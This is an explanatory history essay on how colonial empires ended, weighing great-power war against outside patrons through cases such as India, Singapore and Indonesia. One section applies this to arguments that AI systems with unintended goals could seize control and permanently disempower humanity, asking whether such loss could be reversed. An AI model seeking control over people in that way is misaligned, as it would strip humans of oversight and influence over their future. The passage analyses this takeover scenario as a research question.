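# Great-power war and outside patrons in the ending of colonial empires

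## How colonial empires ended, and why permanence is in question

A colonial empire is a state together with the foreign territories it rules, most of them overseas, whose people have no equal say in how they are governed. The ruling country is called the metropole, as Britain was for India and the Netherlands for the East Indies. In a colony proper, the metropole's officials governed in their own name. In a protectorate, a local monarch kept his throne but gave up control of foreign policy and often much else. After the First World War, the victors also took territories from Germany and the Ottoman Empire and ruled them as mandates under the League of Nations. Nearly all of these places had few European officials, who relied on local princes, chiefs, clerks and soldiers to carry out their orders.

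In 1914 Britain had by far the largest empire, centred on India and including large parts of Africa, south-east Asia and the Caribbean. France held most of north and west Africa, Madagascar and Indochina. The Dutch ruled what is now Indonesia, Belgium the Congo, and Portugal Angola, Mozambique and several smaller possessions. Germany had four African territories and some Pacific islands, and Italy had Libya, Eritrea and part of Somalia. Two newer empires were based outside Europe. The United States governed the Philippines, and Japan governed Korea and Taiwan. Russia, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman state also ruled subject peoples, but in adjoining lands. Historians have often treated such land empires separately from overseas ones. In *Rethinking Decolonization*, Thomas and Thompson (2018) say this separation obscures the subject.

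By 1939 Germany had lost its colonies, Italy had conquered Ethiopia, and Japan had taken Manchuria and much of eastern China. Little territory left European rule between the wars. Most of Ireland did in 1922, Egypt became independent the same year, though Britain kept control of its defence and the Suez Canal, and Iraq followed in 1932. Darwin points out in *The End of the British Empire* that the empire reached its greatest extent as late as 1921. It had broken up within twenty years of the victory of 1945.

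The other empires ended at a similar pace. According to the United Nations, 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when it was founded in 1945. Today, fewer than two million people live in seventeen such territories.

| Period | Main departures, with the metropole in brackets |
|---|---|
| 1946–1949 | The Philippines (United States); India, Pakistan, Burma, Ceylon (Britain); Indonesia (Netherlands) |
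| 1953–1957 | Cambodia, Laos, a divided Vietnam, Morocco, Tunisia (France); Sudan, Ghana, Malaya (Britain) |
| 1958–1962 | Most of French West and Equatorial Africa, Madagascar, Algeria (France); Congo, Rwanda, Burundi (Belgium); Nigeria, Cyprus, Tanganyika, Uganda, Jamaica (Britain) |
| 1963–1968 | Kenya, Malawi, Zambia, Botswana, Guyana, Aden, Mauritius (Britain) |
| 1970–1975 | Fiji, the Gulf protectorates (Britain); Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, Cape Verde, Angola (Portugal); Suriname (Netherlands) |

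The growth of United Nations membership is a rough measure of the end of colonial empires. There were 51 founding members, according to the United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record*, and the German journal *Vereinte Nationen* listed 144 members at the start of 1976. The measure is rough because India was a founding member two years before it became independent, and some later members, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, had never been colonies. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Membership*, former colonial territories make up the great majority of states that have joined since 1945. The steepest rise came in 1960, when seventeen states joined, sixteen of them African. In the same year, the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a speedy and unconditional end to colonialism.

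A newly independent state could have a flag, an anthem and a seat at the United Nations while foreign firms owned its mines and a foreign army guarded its president. Thomas and Thompson call the formal moment "flag independence" and do not treat it as the end of empire, since colonial forms of authority often survived inside the new states. This view rests on an older argument by the historians Jack Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, who held that Britain's colonies were only one part of a larger system of power, which also worked through treaties, gunboats and London finance in countries Britain never governed, such as Argentina. Hack (2019), in *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation*, concludes that if empire was a system of that kind, then decolonisation means the weakening of the whole system, and a colony's freedom is almost incidental to it.

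A client state is formally independent, but its main choices depend on a stronger state. Some ex-colonies were clients for a long time. Others plainly were not, such as India, which stayed out of Britain's Cold War alliances from the start. In Hack's account, British governments hoped to hand power to secure local elites who would tolerate continuing British interests. That hope failed completely in Aden, which Britain left in 1967 and which became a Marxist republic with Soviet and Chinese support. So many of the transfers of power after 1945 count as real recoveries of self-rule and others as partial ones, and each case needs to be checked individually.

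### Explanations for the collapse

Some historians give most of the credit to the colonised, whose strikes, boycotts, mass parties and guerrilla wars made one territory after another too troublesome to govern. Others look to the metropole, where treasury officials and voters came to think the colonies were not worth keeping. Britain, for example, finished the Second World War owing large sums in pounds, known as the sterling balances, to India and other countries that had supplied it. A third explanation is international: war had exhausted the old rulers, the new superpowers had their own reasons to dislike European colonialism, and the United Nations gave its critics a platform. White's *Decolonisation* organises its account of the British case around roughly these three perspectives. Darwin poses much the same choices, asking whether Britain had become too weak in a world of superpowers,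 colonial nationalism had become irresistible, or the British had decided that Europe suited their interests better.

In *Britain's Declining Empire* (2006), Ronald Hyam, a historian of the British Empire, compared four explanations for its end to the ways a cricketer might leave the field. In these accounts, nationalists bowled the British out, imperial overstretch and a weak economy ran them out, they retired hurt after losing their morale, or international critics, especially at the United Nations, booed them off. The historian Bernard Porter reports in *Trying to Make Decolonisation Look Good* that Hyam settles on international pressure and is rather dismissive of the nationalists. Hyam's main concern is how British governments became willing to grant independence to anyone who asked for it.

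Porter doubts that they had ever been far from that point. He argues that the empire had long run on little money, with few staff, a second-rate military and little commitment at home to sustained repression. In his view, a serious Western challenge combined with a mass withdrawal of local cooperation would have ended it at almost any time in the previous hundred years. This is a persuasive account of why the empire was fragile, but a weakness that lasted a century cannot by itself explain the timing of a collapse that took two decades. Something else must have produced the Western challenge or led local collaborators to withdraw their support.

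The cricketing scheme gives collaborators too little attention. Robinson insisted that imperial power largely consisted of bargains with local elites. Gallagher's work on India, which Hack summarises, showed how such bargains could deteriorate without any outside event. The more the British administration interfered with its subjects, to raise revenue or promote development, the more Indians organised in response, first locally, then by province, then nationally. The Indian National Congress grew as a loose coalition of these interests. By 1939 Britain's position as a world power was still largely intact, yet Indians were joining the civil service in growing numbers and had begun to replace British officers in the army. In this case the metropole's own policy strengthened the resistance, so it is hard to separate how much each contributed to the outcome.

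Not everyone who opposed colonial rule wanted a separate state. Thomas and Thompson note that many people in French-speaking Africa claimed political inclusion and social rights within the empire. They warn against starting from the known result and collecting causes that seem to lead there, and they regard the end of empire as contingent, in part on other geopolitical events. They also point out that empires built over centuries disintegrated more or less together, which is hard to explain by local causes alone. Movements of very unequal strength, facing different rulers, won within a few years of one another, which suggests a common cause. But success in one colony may also have led to success in others, since campaigners copied methods that had worked elsewhere, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from the dates alone.

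### War and patrons as separate causes

"International change" covers both great-power wars and outside patrons, which work differently. A great-power war, in which the strongest states of the time fight one another, uses up a ruler's money, ships and soldiers, and sometimes leads to the occupation of the metropole itself. It can weaken an empire even if no one intends to free the colonies. Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808 to control Spain, but the invasion removed the king in whose name officials governed Buenos Aires, Caracas and Mexico City, and by the end of 1824 Spain had lost the American mainland.

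A patron is an outside state that helps a subject people against its ruler, either by pressuring the ruler or by giving the subjects money, arms, refuge or recognition. Patrons help deliberately, but rarely for the sake of the subjects' freedom. France allied with the American rebels in 1778 and sent them money, troops and a fleet. It did so to weaken Britain, and it continued to rule its own slave colonies in the Caribbean.

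War creates an opening, a period when events outside a colony weaken its ruler's ability to hold it. A ruler that survives the war may rebuild its army and return, and there may be little to stop it if nobody in the colony has organised in the meantime. A patron's help can outlast the war, but it depends on the patron's interests. The patron may lose patience, make a deal with the ruler, or expect obedience in return and end up with a client state.

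The two causes should also leave different evidence. If war ended the empires, colonies should break away after their rulers suffer heavy losses, even those without foreign help. If patrons ended them, rulers should give way under outside pressure even when their forces are undefeated, as Britain did at Suez in 1956. In the most important cases, both conditions were present. The Second World War weakened the European colonial powers and left the United States and the Soviet Union strong enough to act as patrons almost anywhere. Any independence won after 1945 therefore came after a great-power war and in a world of potential patrons, so the dates of independence alone are consistent with either explanation.

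War and patronage both require an outside power, meaning an actor beyond the ruler's control that is strong enough to weaken or deter the ruler. Resistance from below does not require one by definition, but it may in practice, given the balance of force. Thomas and Thompson observe that anti-colonial movements ejected rulers who, with rare exceptions, had greater access to military power than they did. Many of those movements used what resources they had to appeal to opinion abroad and shame the metropole before it. Such appeals still require an audience whose disapproval the ruler has reason to mind.

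### Permanence in arguments about AI

The question of how empires end has recently begun to interest people concerned with artificial intelligence. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that AI could disempower humanity, meaning that humans would lose effective influence over the decisions that shape their future. In a common version of the argument, people will become able to build AI systems capable of taking control from them, and competition will ensure that someone builds them. Some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend, and they will seek control because it is useful for almost any goal, and will get it. The usual conclusion is that humanity will lose its power permanently. Much of the argument's moral importance depends on that permanence, since a defeat that humans could reverse after a century would be a much less serious disaster than one they could never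 reverse. Defenders of the argument sometimes compare humanity's future with the present position of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human plans they cannot influence.

Permanence, though, is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI-related failures might lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if humans have lost meaningful influence and realistic means of restoring it are permanently absent. A finite interruption of control does not qualify, however complete it is. They therefore distinguish *H*, the amount of effective agency humans have at a given time, from *Q*, the probability of avoiding permanent loss. *H* ranges from 0 for no agency to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is defined as P(not *E* | *F*), where *F* is some hazardous process involving AI and *E* is the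 permanent loss of agency, so a low *Q* means that permanent loss is likely given that process. *H* can be low when *Q* is not, and even a low *Q* is only an estimate, which does not show that the loss has become irreversible.

Colonial history has many examples of the gap between the two. Most inhabitants of the Belgian Congo in 1910 had almost no influence over their government, so their *H* would have been close to zero, yet the country was independent fifty years later. Informed people at the time were poor judges of such prospects. In 1927 Lester Pearson, then a young history lecturer in Toronto and later prime minister of Canada, told his students he could confidently imagine a class a hundred years later studying how Britain had solved its imperial problems. Most of Britain's colonies gained self-government within twenty-five years of 1943, when the British politician Herbert Morrison,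 quoted by Porter, said that self-government for some colonies would be like giving a child of ten "latch-keys, bank accounts and shotguns".

These recoveries give some reason to doubt that domination by a stronger party must last for ever, but a weaker one than they first appear to. The gap between Britain and India was small compared with the gap that AI researchers have in mind, and Indians could learn and use their rulers' law, languages and weapons. The sample also omits less favourable cases, such as Aboriginal Australians and the native peoples of North America, whom settlers outnumbered and dispossessed and who have not regained sovereignty over most of their land. The value of the precedent depends on which explanation of decolonisation is right. If colonised peoples recovered self-rule chiefly through their own organisation and the ruler's need for their cooperation, its relevance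 to humans under AI rule would depend on whether the AI systems still needed human cooperation. If the decisive help came from outside powers, humans would need an outside power too, and there might be none in a world that AI systems controlled entirely.

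## The case that the World Wars exhausted the empires

The historian John Darwin has made the fullest case that war destroyed the British Empire. In the conclusion to *The Empire Project* (2009), he argues that the fate of the British system "was largely determined by geopolitical forces over which the British themselves had little control". Britain expanded in the nineteenth century because conditions in Europe and East Asia left it unusually free to do so, and its defences relied on a fine balance of naval and military power. Germany, Italy and Japan wrecked that balance. Darwin calls the result the "strategic catastrophe of 1938 to 1942" and treats Britain's recovery after 1945 as temporary.

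Jack Gallagher, who supervised Darwin's doctorate, saw a less even decline. In lectures he gave at Oxford in 1974, later published as *The Decline, Revival and Fall of the British Empire*, he argued that parts of the empire were already decaying between the wars and that Britain then revived it to fight. Loveridge's review, *The Decline, Revival and Fall of the British Empire by John Gallagher*, stresses that Gallagher did not think the Second World War had abruptly derailed a healthy system. Gallagher thought the revival itself ruined the empire. Darwin's memoir, *John Andrew Gallagher 1919–1980* (2007), explains that it left Britain with vast new debts and used up what remained of its political influence, above all in India. Gallagher saw the end itself as quiet. "At last, without convulsion, without tremor and without agony, the great ship goes down," he wrote, in a line that Porter quotes.

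Richard Overy, a historian of the Second World War, covers a longer period and more empires. In *The Many Wars Within the Last Great War*, an extract from his book *Blood and Ruins*, he describes the fighting from Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 to the insurgencies after 1945 as "the last imperial war". He treats it and the First World War as two stages of a single imperial crisis. Germany, Italy and Japan wanted empires largely because Britain and France had them, and the outcome "brought to an end half a millennium of colonialism". On this account the old empires helped to provoke the war that ended them, so it was not wholly an accident from outside. Nobody in Lagos or Delhi could have started or stopped the war, however, so for the colonies it was still an outside event.

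Darwin mainly emphasizes Britain's defeats, while Gallagher emphasizes the cost of its victory. If defeat weakened the empire, the colonies that an enemy overran should have left first, and the others might have stayed. If the cost of fighting weakened it, colonies that no enemy conquered should also have become too hard to hold. India is the best place to look for an effect of cost, because Japanese armies reached only its eastern edge.

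### Money, soldiers, promises and occupation

A government in a long war spends far more than it can raise in taxes, so it borrows, buys on credit and sells its foreign investments. Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7 billion in 1919, and part of the new debt was owed to the United States. According to Gresham College's *The Rise and Fall of the British Empire*, Britain's naval supremacy and the pound's international dominance both began to decline in 1914. Gallagher found that British ministers faced pressure throughout the interwar years from both debt and voters who disliked expensive commitments abroad.

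The Second World War cost much more. Britain used up a quarter of its national wealth, according to figures that Hack takes from Darwin, and for a time switched more than half of its export trade to war production. Large debts replaced its overseas investments. Thomas (2014), in *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World*, describes Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium in 1945 as financially exhausted, facing huge rebuilding tasks at home and looking to Washington for relief.

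Poverty can also make a ruler more determined to keep its colonies. Britain badly needed the dollars earned by Malayan rubber and tin and West African cocoa, and Darwin (2011), in an article for the BBC, writes that the Labour government was determined to exploit the tropical colonies more effectively for this reason. Historians have called the influx of officials and development schemes that followed a "second colonial occupation". Debt therefore made Britain less able to hold its colonies but more eager to keep them. Closer interference in farming, trade and wages later strengthened nationalist movements, which Britain could not afford to suppress everywhere.

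Both wars also took men. Sundaram (2015), in *Arriving in the Nick of Time*, calls the Indian Army Britain's strategic reserve in the First World War. India sent more than 150,000 troops to the Western Front, where they reinforced the British line in the critical months of 1914 and 1915. The province of Punjab supplied most of the army's soldiers, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and by the armistice over a million Indians, including labourers, had served abroad.

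According to Jackson (2015), in *The British Empire, 1939–1945*, India provided nearly 2.5 million men in the Second World War, Canada over a million, Australia just under a million, South Africa 410,000, New Zealand 215,000 and the colonies together more than 500,000. Over two-fifths of these men came from India. Civilians also worked for the war, often under compulsion. After Japan took Malaya, Britain expanded tin mining in Nigeria with forced labour, and Africa's share of world rubber output rose from 1 per cent in 1939 to 30 per cent in 1945. Prices rose faster than wages across much of sub-Saharan Africa. Jackson calls the Allied victory "pyrrhic" for the empire, partly because Britain had asked so much of people who were at war only because it ruled them.

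Rulers who needed wartime help from their colonies made promises to get it. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, told the House of Commons that Britain's aim was the "progressive realisation of responsible government" in India, as part of the empire. He gave no date, and the British government would judge when India was ready for each step. But he had conceded in principle that Indians would one day govern India, and no later government felt able to withdraw that concession.

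The promise was worth little in the short run. A reform act of 1919 gave Indians control of some provincial departments. The same year, the Rowlatt Act extended wartime powers of detention without trial into peacetime, and at Amritsar troops under General Reginald Dyer fired on an unarmed crowd, killing at least 379 people by the official count. Britain had enough force to break its word, or to delay keeping it, for a generation. It had much less when the time came to keep the promises it made during the Second World War.

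France was more careful about what it offered. A conference of its colonial governors at Brazzaville in 1944 recommended reforms but expressly ruled out self-government. Germany had overrun France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but not Britain, in May and June 1940, which left colonial officials of the defeated countries to decide whom to serve. The governor-general of the Belgian Congo sided with his exiled government in London. Most French colonies obeyed Marshal Pétain's regime at Vichy, which collaborated with Germany, while Chad and most of French Equatorial Africa joined General de Gaulle. In September 1940 a British fleet carried de Gaulle to Dakar, the capital of French West Africa, and the French garrison drove him off.

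Thomas argues that such collaboration discredited any Dutch, Belgian or French claim to a right to rule other societies. Nationalists from Algeria to Vietnam also took the Resistance as an example, since its members had gone from outlaws to government, and adopted its argument that people may resist unjust foreign rule. France lost Syria and Lebanon almost at once. British troops had been there since 1941, and when French forces shelled Damascus in May 1945, Churchill ordered them to cease fire. This case supports the exhaustion argument only in part, because although the defeat of 1940 had let the British in, the French left only after a direct order from a stronger state.

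The other occupied countries lost their main colonies at different times. The Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence in December 1949, but Belgium, which Germany had invaded on the same day as the Netherlands, kept the Congo until 1960. German occupation of the metropole was evidently not enough to end an empire quickly. The obvious difference is that Japan had seized Indonesia, while nobody had seized the Congo. Portugal stayed neutral and kept its African territories longest, which fits the exhaustion argument. However, Thomas also finds that popular enthusiasm for empire was stronger after 1945 than before in both Portugal and France, even though France had been defeated and occupied.

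The First World War is evidence against the view that exhaustion was sufficient to end empires. It brought debt, mass recruitment and a promise to India, yet the British and French empires emerged larger, with new mandates. Gresham College's *Decolonization* notes that the victors took the losers' colonies after 1918 but lost their own after 1945. Despite the concessions to Ireland and Egypt, Darwin concluded that it is difficult to show that the disintegration of the British system had become inevitable before 1939.

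Darwin replies that the second war differed in kind from the first. As Hack summarises it, he holds that the defeats of 1939 to 1942 permanently damaged the British system in four ways. They ended Britain's exceptionally close ties with self-governing dominions such as Australia, freed India, turned Britain from the world's great creditor into a debtor, and made the United States, the Soviet Union and nationalist China major powers. The United States and Russia had largely withdrawn from the affairs of the European empires after 1918, but they did not do so after 1945. This is a fair answer, but the rise of new powers is different from the exhaustion of old ones. Without a strong United States, a bankrupt Britain might have kept its empire, as an indebted Britain did in the 1920s. Darwin therefore partly concedes that potential patrons mattered too.

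### Britain and India, 1939–1947

In the nineteenth century India had been very profitable for Britain. Gallagher and Seal, in *Britain and India between the Wars*, describe it as the best customer of Britain's most important industry, a safe place to invest and a crucial part of the balance of payments. Indian taxpayers also paid for an army that London could send abroad and for many of the British regiments stationed in India.

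This arrangement had begun to fail well before 1939. As the British came to need more cooperation from Indian politicians, they could ask less of Indian taxpayers. London had to pay for the Indian troops it wanted at Shanghai in 1927, and by 1938 it was also paying most of the cost of replacing the army's ageing equipment. Gallagher compared the Indian Army of these years to a fire brigade working under contract.

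The Indian army had about 200,000 men when war broke out and grew more than tenfold. *The Raj at War*, a history of wartime India, calls it the largest volunteer army in history on its cover. In the first months of the war, the British and Indian governments agreed that India would pay what its forces would have cost in peacetime, plus the cost of its own local defence. Britain paid for most of the rest, including Indian divisions fighting in Africa and Italy. Gallagher remarked that "in military terms, … India during the war exploited Britain", which is fair if one considers only how the two governments divided the costs.

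Britain did not have the money to pay India for war supplies, so it bought them on credit. If the War Office in London ordered boots from a factory in Cawnpore, the government of India paid the factory in rupees. London then credited the same value in pounds to India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, which issued new rupees against them. India could not spend most of the pounds during the war, because Britain had few goods to export and restricted the exchange of pounds for dollars. In effect, India was lending Britain the price of the boots. The orders were enormous. Phil Craig, whose history of the period was reviewed in Inside Story, writes that by 1945 India was making as much clothing, cement, medicine and weaponry as South Africa, New Zealand and Australia combined.

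India used some of its new pounds to pay off old debts to British investors, and the rest accumulated. By 1946, according to Thomas, India held £1.3 billion in sterling assets, and other imperial territories held over £1 billion more. India had become Britain's largest creditor within the empire.

Ordinary Indians paid for this loan through inflation, since the government was printing rupees while the army bought up goods. In Bengal, requisitioning, rising prices and a breakdown of the grain market led to a famine in 1943 that the authorities were slow to relieve. Jackson estimates that between 1.5 and 4 million people died, and Thomas puts the toll at some 3 million by the end of 1944. Thomas judges that the famine utterly discredited British rule. It is probably the clearest case of the war effort destroying the authority it was supposed to defend.

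The political bargain had already broken down. In 1939 the viceroy, the king's representative in India, had declared India at war without consulting its elected politicians, and the Congress ministries that ran most of the provinces resigned in protest. In March 1942, after Singapore and Rangoon had fallen to Japan, Churchill's cabinet sent one of its members, Sir Stafford Cripps, to Delhi with an offer. After the war an elected Indian body would write a constitution, and India would become a dominion free to leave the Commonwealth, though any province could stay out of the new state. Britain would keep control of defence until the constitution was written. Congress rejected the offer in April because it wanted real power at once and objected to letting provinces opt out.

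President Franklin Roosevelt wanted Indian support against Japan and thought that Britain could get it only by giving up power. On 10 March he suggested to Churchill that India set up a temporary government, modelled on the one the American states had formed after their revolution. His envoy in Delhi, Louis Johnson, tried to broker a compromise over defence. When the talks collapsed, Roosevelt asked Churchill to keep Cripps in India for another attempt. Churchill refused, and Roosevelt, who needed Britain as an ally, did not insist. American pressure, Labour ministers in London and the approach of the Japanese army had all helped to produce the offer, but American pressure did not win further concessions. The offer mattered later because Britain had promised independence after the war in terms that were hard to retract.

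In August 1942 Congress called on the British to "quit India". The government arrested Gandhi and the other leaders within hours. Crowds across northern India cut telegraph wires, tore up railway lines and burned police stations, and the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Churchill it was the most serious rebellion since 1857. Britain put it down within weeks, using more than fifty battalions and in a few places firing on crowds from the air. Many Congress leaders stayed in prison until 1945.

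In the summer of 1942 Britain was close to its weakest, yet it crushed the largest Indian rising in eighty-five years, which is hard to explain if the war had simply exhausted the empire. The war had made repression easier by filling India with troops, supplying emergency laws and censorship, and letting the government treat its opponents as helpers of Japan. British control tightened further the following year. The historian C. A. Bayly writes in a British Academy article that the generals in London several times considered abandoning India as a base in 1943 and early 1944. The army responded to the crisis by taking a much larger part in governing the country, in what he calls a significant military intervention, if not quite a coup.

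Darwin answers that Britain could not keep up this level of force after the war. Within months of victory, he writes, it was "glaringly obvious" that Britain could not defeat another mass campaign by Congress, because British officials were exhausted and there were too few troops. Events in 1946 support him. British conscripts wanted to go home, and in January airmen at several stations in India struck over slow demobilization. In February sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied at Bombay, and the mutiny spread to other ports. London had stopped recruiting British officials for the Indian Civil Service during the war, so district officers were few and tired. By September Lord Wavell, who had succeeded Linlithgow as viceroy in 1943, was warning that Britain could not govern the whole of India for more than about another eighteen months.

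Even so, Britain had plenty of soldiers in absolute terms. It kept conscription in peacetime, and Hack notes that two million men had passed through National Service by the time the last of them left in 1963. In the 1950s it fought long campaigns in Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus. It could have sent more troops to India if it had been willing to strip Germany and the Middle East of them and ask a weary electorate to support a war against some 400 million people. Britain was exhausted in the sense that holding India would have taken too much away from everything else it wanted to do, because Congress could bring out a mass movement across the country. The same war debt would have posed little danger to British rule in a colony where nobody was ready to rebel.

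A shortage of money also limited Britain's choices. The United States ended its wartime aid abruptly in August 1945, and the economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington to negotiate a loan. In July 1946 Congress approved $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, or about £930 million at the exchange rate of the time. Britain's debt to India alone was some two-fifths larger. As a condition of the loan, Britain had to make sterling convertible within a year of the loan taking effect, which meant letting foreigners exchange the pounds they earned from current trade for dollars.

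Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister, announced on 20 February 1947 that Britain would leave India by June 1948. Some of the best evidence for the exhaustion argument comes from the days around this announcement. Two days before it, his government said it would hand the problem of Palestine to the United Nations, and the day after it, the government told Washington that it could no longer pay to support Greece and Turkey. All this happened during a fuel shortage that had shut factories across Britain. Britain was paying for its position in India, Palestine, Greece and Turkey, which otherwise had little in common. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, gave the reason for leaving India, as quoted by the columnist Murphy: Britain was not wanted there and had "not got the force to squash" those who opposed it.

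The currency crisis of summer 1947 cannot have caused Britain's withdrawal from India, which Attlee had announced in February, but it does confirm how little money Britain had in reserve. Sterling became convertible on 15 July, and holders of pounds rushed to change them into dollars. The government suspended convertibility on 20 August, five days after India and Pakistan became independent. By then, most of the American loan had been spent. Britain also had to negotiate hard with India, Australia and its other creditors in 1946 and 1947 so that they would not draw on their sterling balances all at once. Thomas explains that they agreed to stopgap arrangements because a collapse of the pound would have destroyed the value of what Britain owed them.

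Britain's debt to India removed much of the reason for staying, though it did not compel Britain to leave, since the debt would have existed whoever governed in Delhi. India no longer owed money to British investors on the old scale, and it no longer paid for British defence. Attlee's government also expected to lose less than it did. According to Darwin, it hoped that a united, self-governing India would remain in the imperial defence system and keep its army whole. Growing violence between Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs ended that hope, and with partition Britain lost the army that had provided most of its military strength east of Suez.

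The same exhaustion took longer to affect sub-Saharan Africa, which was a strategic backwater for most of the war. Thomas writes that in 1945 neither colonial officials nor most African nationalists thought independence was achievable soon. According to Darwin, as late as 1959 Britain had publicly scheduled only a degree of self-government for Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika, yet all three were independent by the end of 1963. By then the fighting had been over for eighteen years and Britain had long since ended rationing. The war can explain why Britain had lost India's soldiers and much of its own wealth, but not why it abandoned its timetable for these colonies within four years.

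## What Japan's conquests did to European rule in Asia

War debts and mobilisation weakened Britain in India while British officials still governed there, but colonial rule collapsed more abruptly east of India. Between December 1941 and May 1942, Japan conquered Hong Kong, Malaya, Singapore, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and most of Burma. Japanese garrisons had already entered French Indochina in 1940 and 1941, and its Vichy-loyal governor stayed in office only because Japan found him useful. Thomas treats Japan's supremacy as the first of two shocks to European colonialism in southern and eastern Asia, followed by American dominance around the Pacific after 1945.

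Historians explain the effect of the Japanese conquests in two ways. One explanation is that quick, public defeats destroyed the belief that Europeans could not be beaten, which had helped sustain their rule. The other is that the occupations, rather than the defeats, weakened European rule. Japan removed the colonial administrations, trained local armed forces, and then surrendered so suddenly in August 1945 that for some weeks no European was there to take over. The first explanation implies that one humiliation could undo an empire even if its army later returned, while the second implies that an outside power had to remove the ruler physically and keep it away while others organised.

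### Singapore and the belief in European superiority

Malay policemen and Chinese clerks cooperated with their few European superiors partly because they expected the British to still be there in twenty years, and rebels expected to lose for the same reason. A spectacular defeat could change everyone's expectations at once, even those of people who had never met a nationalist.

Singapore was the most spectacular of the defeats because Britain had advertised its strength there. According to Singapore's National Library Board (2013), newspapers called the island impregnable and a "Gibraltar of the East". It had heavy coastal guns and a large naval base but no permanent fleet, since Britain planned to send ships when a threat arose. Britain sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*, but Japanese forces sank both on 10 December 1941, two days after Japanese troops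 landed in northern Malaya and southern Thailand. The troops moved down the peninsula in motor vehicles and on bicycles, and by 31 January 1942 the last Allied troops had retreated across the causeway to Singapore.

Lieutenant General Arthur Percival then had about 85,000 men, of whom about 70,000 were armed. Many were new recruits or worn out from the retreat. Percival spread them around the coast and put his strongest units east of the causeway, near the naval base. On the night of 8 February about 13,000 Japanese troops crossed to the north-west shore. Within three days they had taken Bukit Timah, where the British kept their fuel and supplies. By 15 February the city had 24 hours of water and three days of food left, and Percival surrendered.

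Sources differ on how many troops surrendered at Singapore. *Singapore surrenders*, a page on the website WW2History, puts the number at more than 60,000 and the Japanese force at around 35,000. Rogers, in *The Fall of Singapore*, counts about 80,000 prisoners on the island and another 50,000 from the earlier fighting in Malaya. By either count, the Japanese force was smaller than the one it defeated. Churchill called the surrender "the worst disaster and the largest capitulation in British history" (quoted in Green 2013, *The Fall of Singapore 1942*).

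Lee Kuan Yew, later Singapore's first prime minister, was an eighteen-year-old student at Raffles College when he heard British engineers blow up the causeway. He told a fellow student, "That is the end of the British Empire," according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The old man*. His family had brought him up to regard British rule as "the natural order of things". Landow's *The Flight of Colonial Administrators at the Japanese Invasion* quotes Lee's memoirs on how he lost that view. On 16 December 1941, white officials and civilians slipped away from the island of Penang at night and left its Asian inhabitants to the Japanese. Lee wrote that seventy days of such failures shattered colonial society, "and with it all the assumptions of the Englishman's superiority", though he admitted that some of the stories about cowardly Europeans may have been exaggerated.

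Sutan Sjahrir, an Indonesian socialist who became his country's first prime minister, remembered a similar mood on Java. He wrote that ordinary Indonesians saw the invasion as punishment for Dutch arrogance and oppression. Thomas also accepts that the collapses of 1942 destroyed the remaining belief in European invincibility.

Lee published his memoirs in 1998, however, after a career that had begun in opposition to the British. The memoirs also contain evidence against overstating the importance of prestige. Lee noted that many Chinese in Singapore had gone to Chinese-language schools, where teachers from China did not recognise white supremacy at all. These people therefore had no belief in white supremacy to lose when Japan defeated the British. Communists had been organising strikes in Malaya's tin mines and at the Singapore dockyard since 1937, when Britain's military reputation was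 still intact. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 had also delighted nationalists across Asia, but the European empires survived for another generation.

The occupation itself also influenced Lee. In History Today's *Lee Kuan Yew’s Singapore Story*, the historian Albert Lau describes how a Japanese soldier slapped Lee and made him kneel for failing to bow. Lee later wrote that the war had convinced him that neither Britain nor Japan was entitled to bully his people. But he then went to England to study law, and did not help found a party until 1954. Contempt for the British might have made him willing to oppose them, but he still needed an organisation and some chance of success.

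### Indonesia, Burma and Vietnam under occupation

The Dutch surrendered Java on 8 March 1942, a week after the Japanese landed. Japan interned the Dutch soldiers and most Dutch civilians, roughly 100,000 of them, and gave many of their posts to Indonesians. It also freed Sukarno, a nationalist whom the Dutch had exiled to Sumatra, and allowed him to address rallies and speak on the radio. In return he helped Japan recruit labour. Sukarno had been well known before the war, but the Dutch had never let him reach villages all over Java.

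In October 1943 the Japanese army on Java, short of men and expecting an Allied landing, created a local defence force called PETA, from the Indonesian for "Defenders of the Homeland". By the end of the war it had about 37,000 men on Java, and a sister force on Sumatra had about 20,000. Indonesians commanded PETA's battalions under Japanese supervision and learned guerrilla tactics. The Dutch had never let Indonesians form an army of this kind. In February 1945 a PETA unit at Blitar in eastern Java rebelled against the Japanese.

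As Japan's position worsened, its prime minister promised Indonesia independence in September 1944 without giving a date, and by the following summer a committee of Indonesians had drafted a constitution. Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945. The next day young activists, who did not want independence as a gift from Japan, took Sukarno and his colleague Mohammad Hatta to a PETA barracks outside Jakarta and pressed them to declare it themselves. Sukarno and Hatta returned that night and agreed a short declaration with other leaders in the house of a sympathetic Japanese admiral. Sukarno read it out in front of his house on 17 August.

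When Sukarno proclaimed Indonesia's independence in August 1945, no Allied army was near enough to stop him. Responsibility for Java had passed from the American to the British command on the day Japan surrendered, and British troops did not reach Jakarta until the end of September. The Dutch had hardly any troops to send. The Japanese disbanded PETA, the Indonesian volunteer force they had created, within days of the proclamation, but its officers and men soon joined the new republican army, whose first commander, Sudirman, had led a PETA battalion. Some Japanese garrisons handed their weapons to the Indonesians, most importantly at Surabaya in October. By the time the British arrived, Indonesians were running much of the railway system and the civil service in the republic's name. The Dutch fought until 1949 but did not regain their colony.

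Japan began training Burmese nationalists before it invaded Burma. Aung San, a former student leader, left the country in 1940 to look for help in China, where Japanese agents found him. In 1941 Japan trained him and twenty-nine other Burmese, known as the "Thirty Comrades". In December they founded the Burma Independence Army in Bangkok, which followed the Japanese into Burma and picked up thousands of recruits on the way. Japan was a demanding patron. It soon dissolved this unruly force and replaced it with a smaller one, and Japanese commanders remained in charge after Japan granted Burma independence in August 1943.

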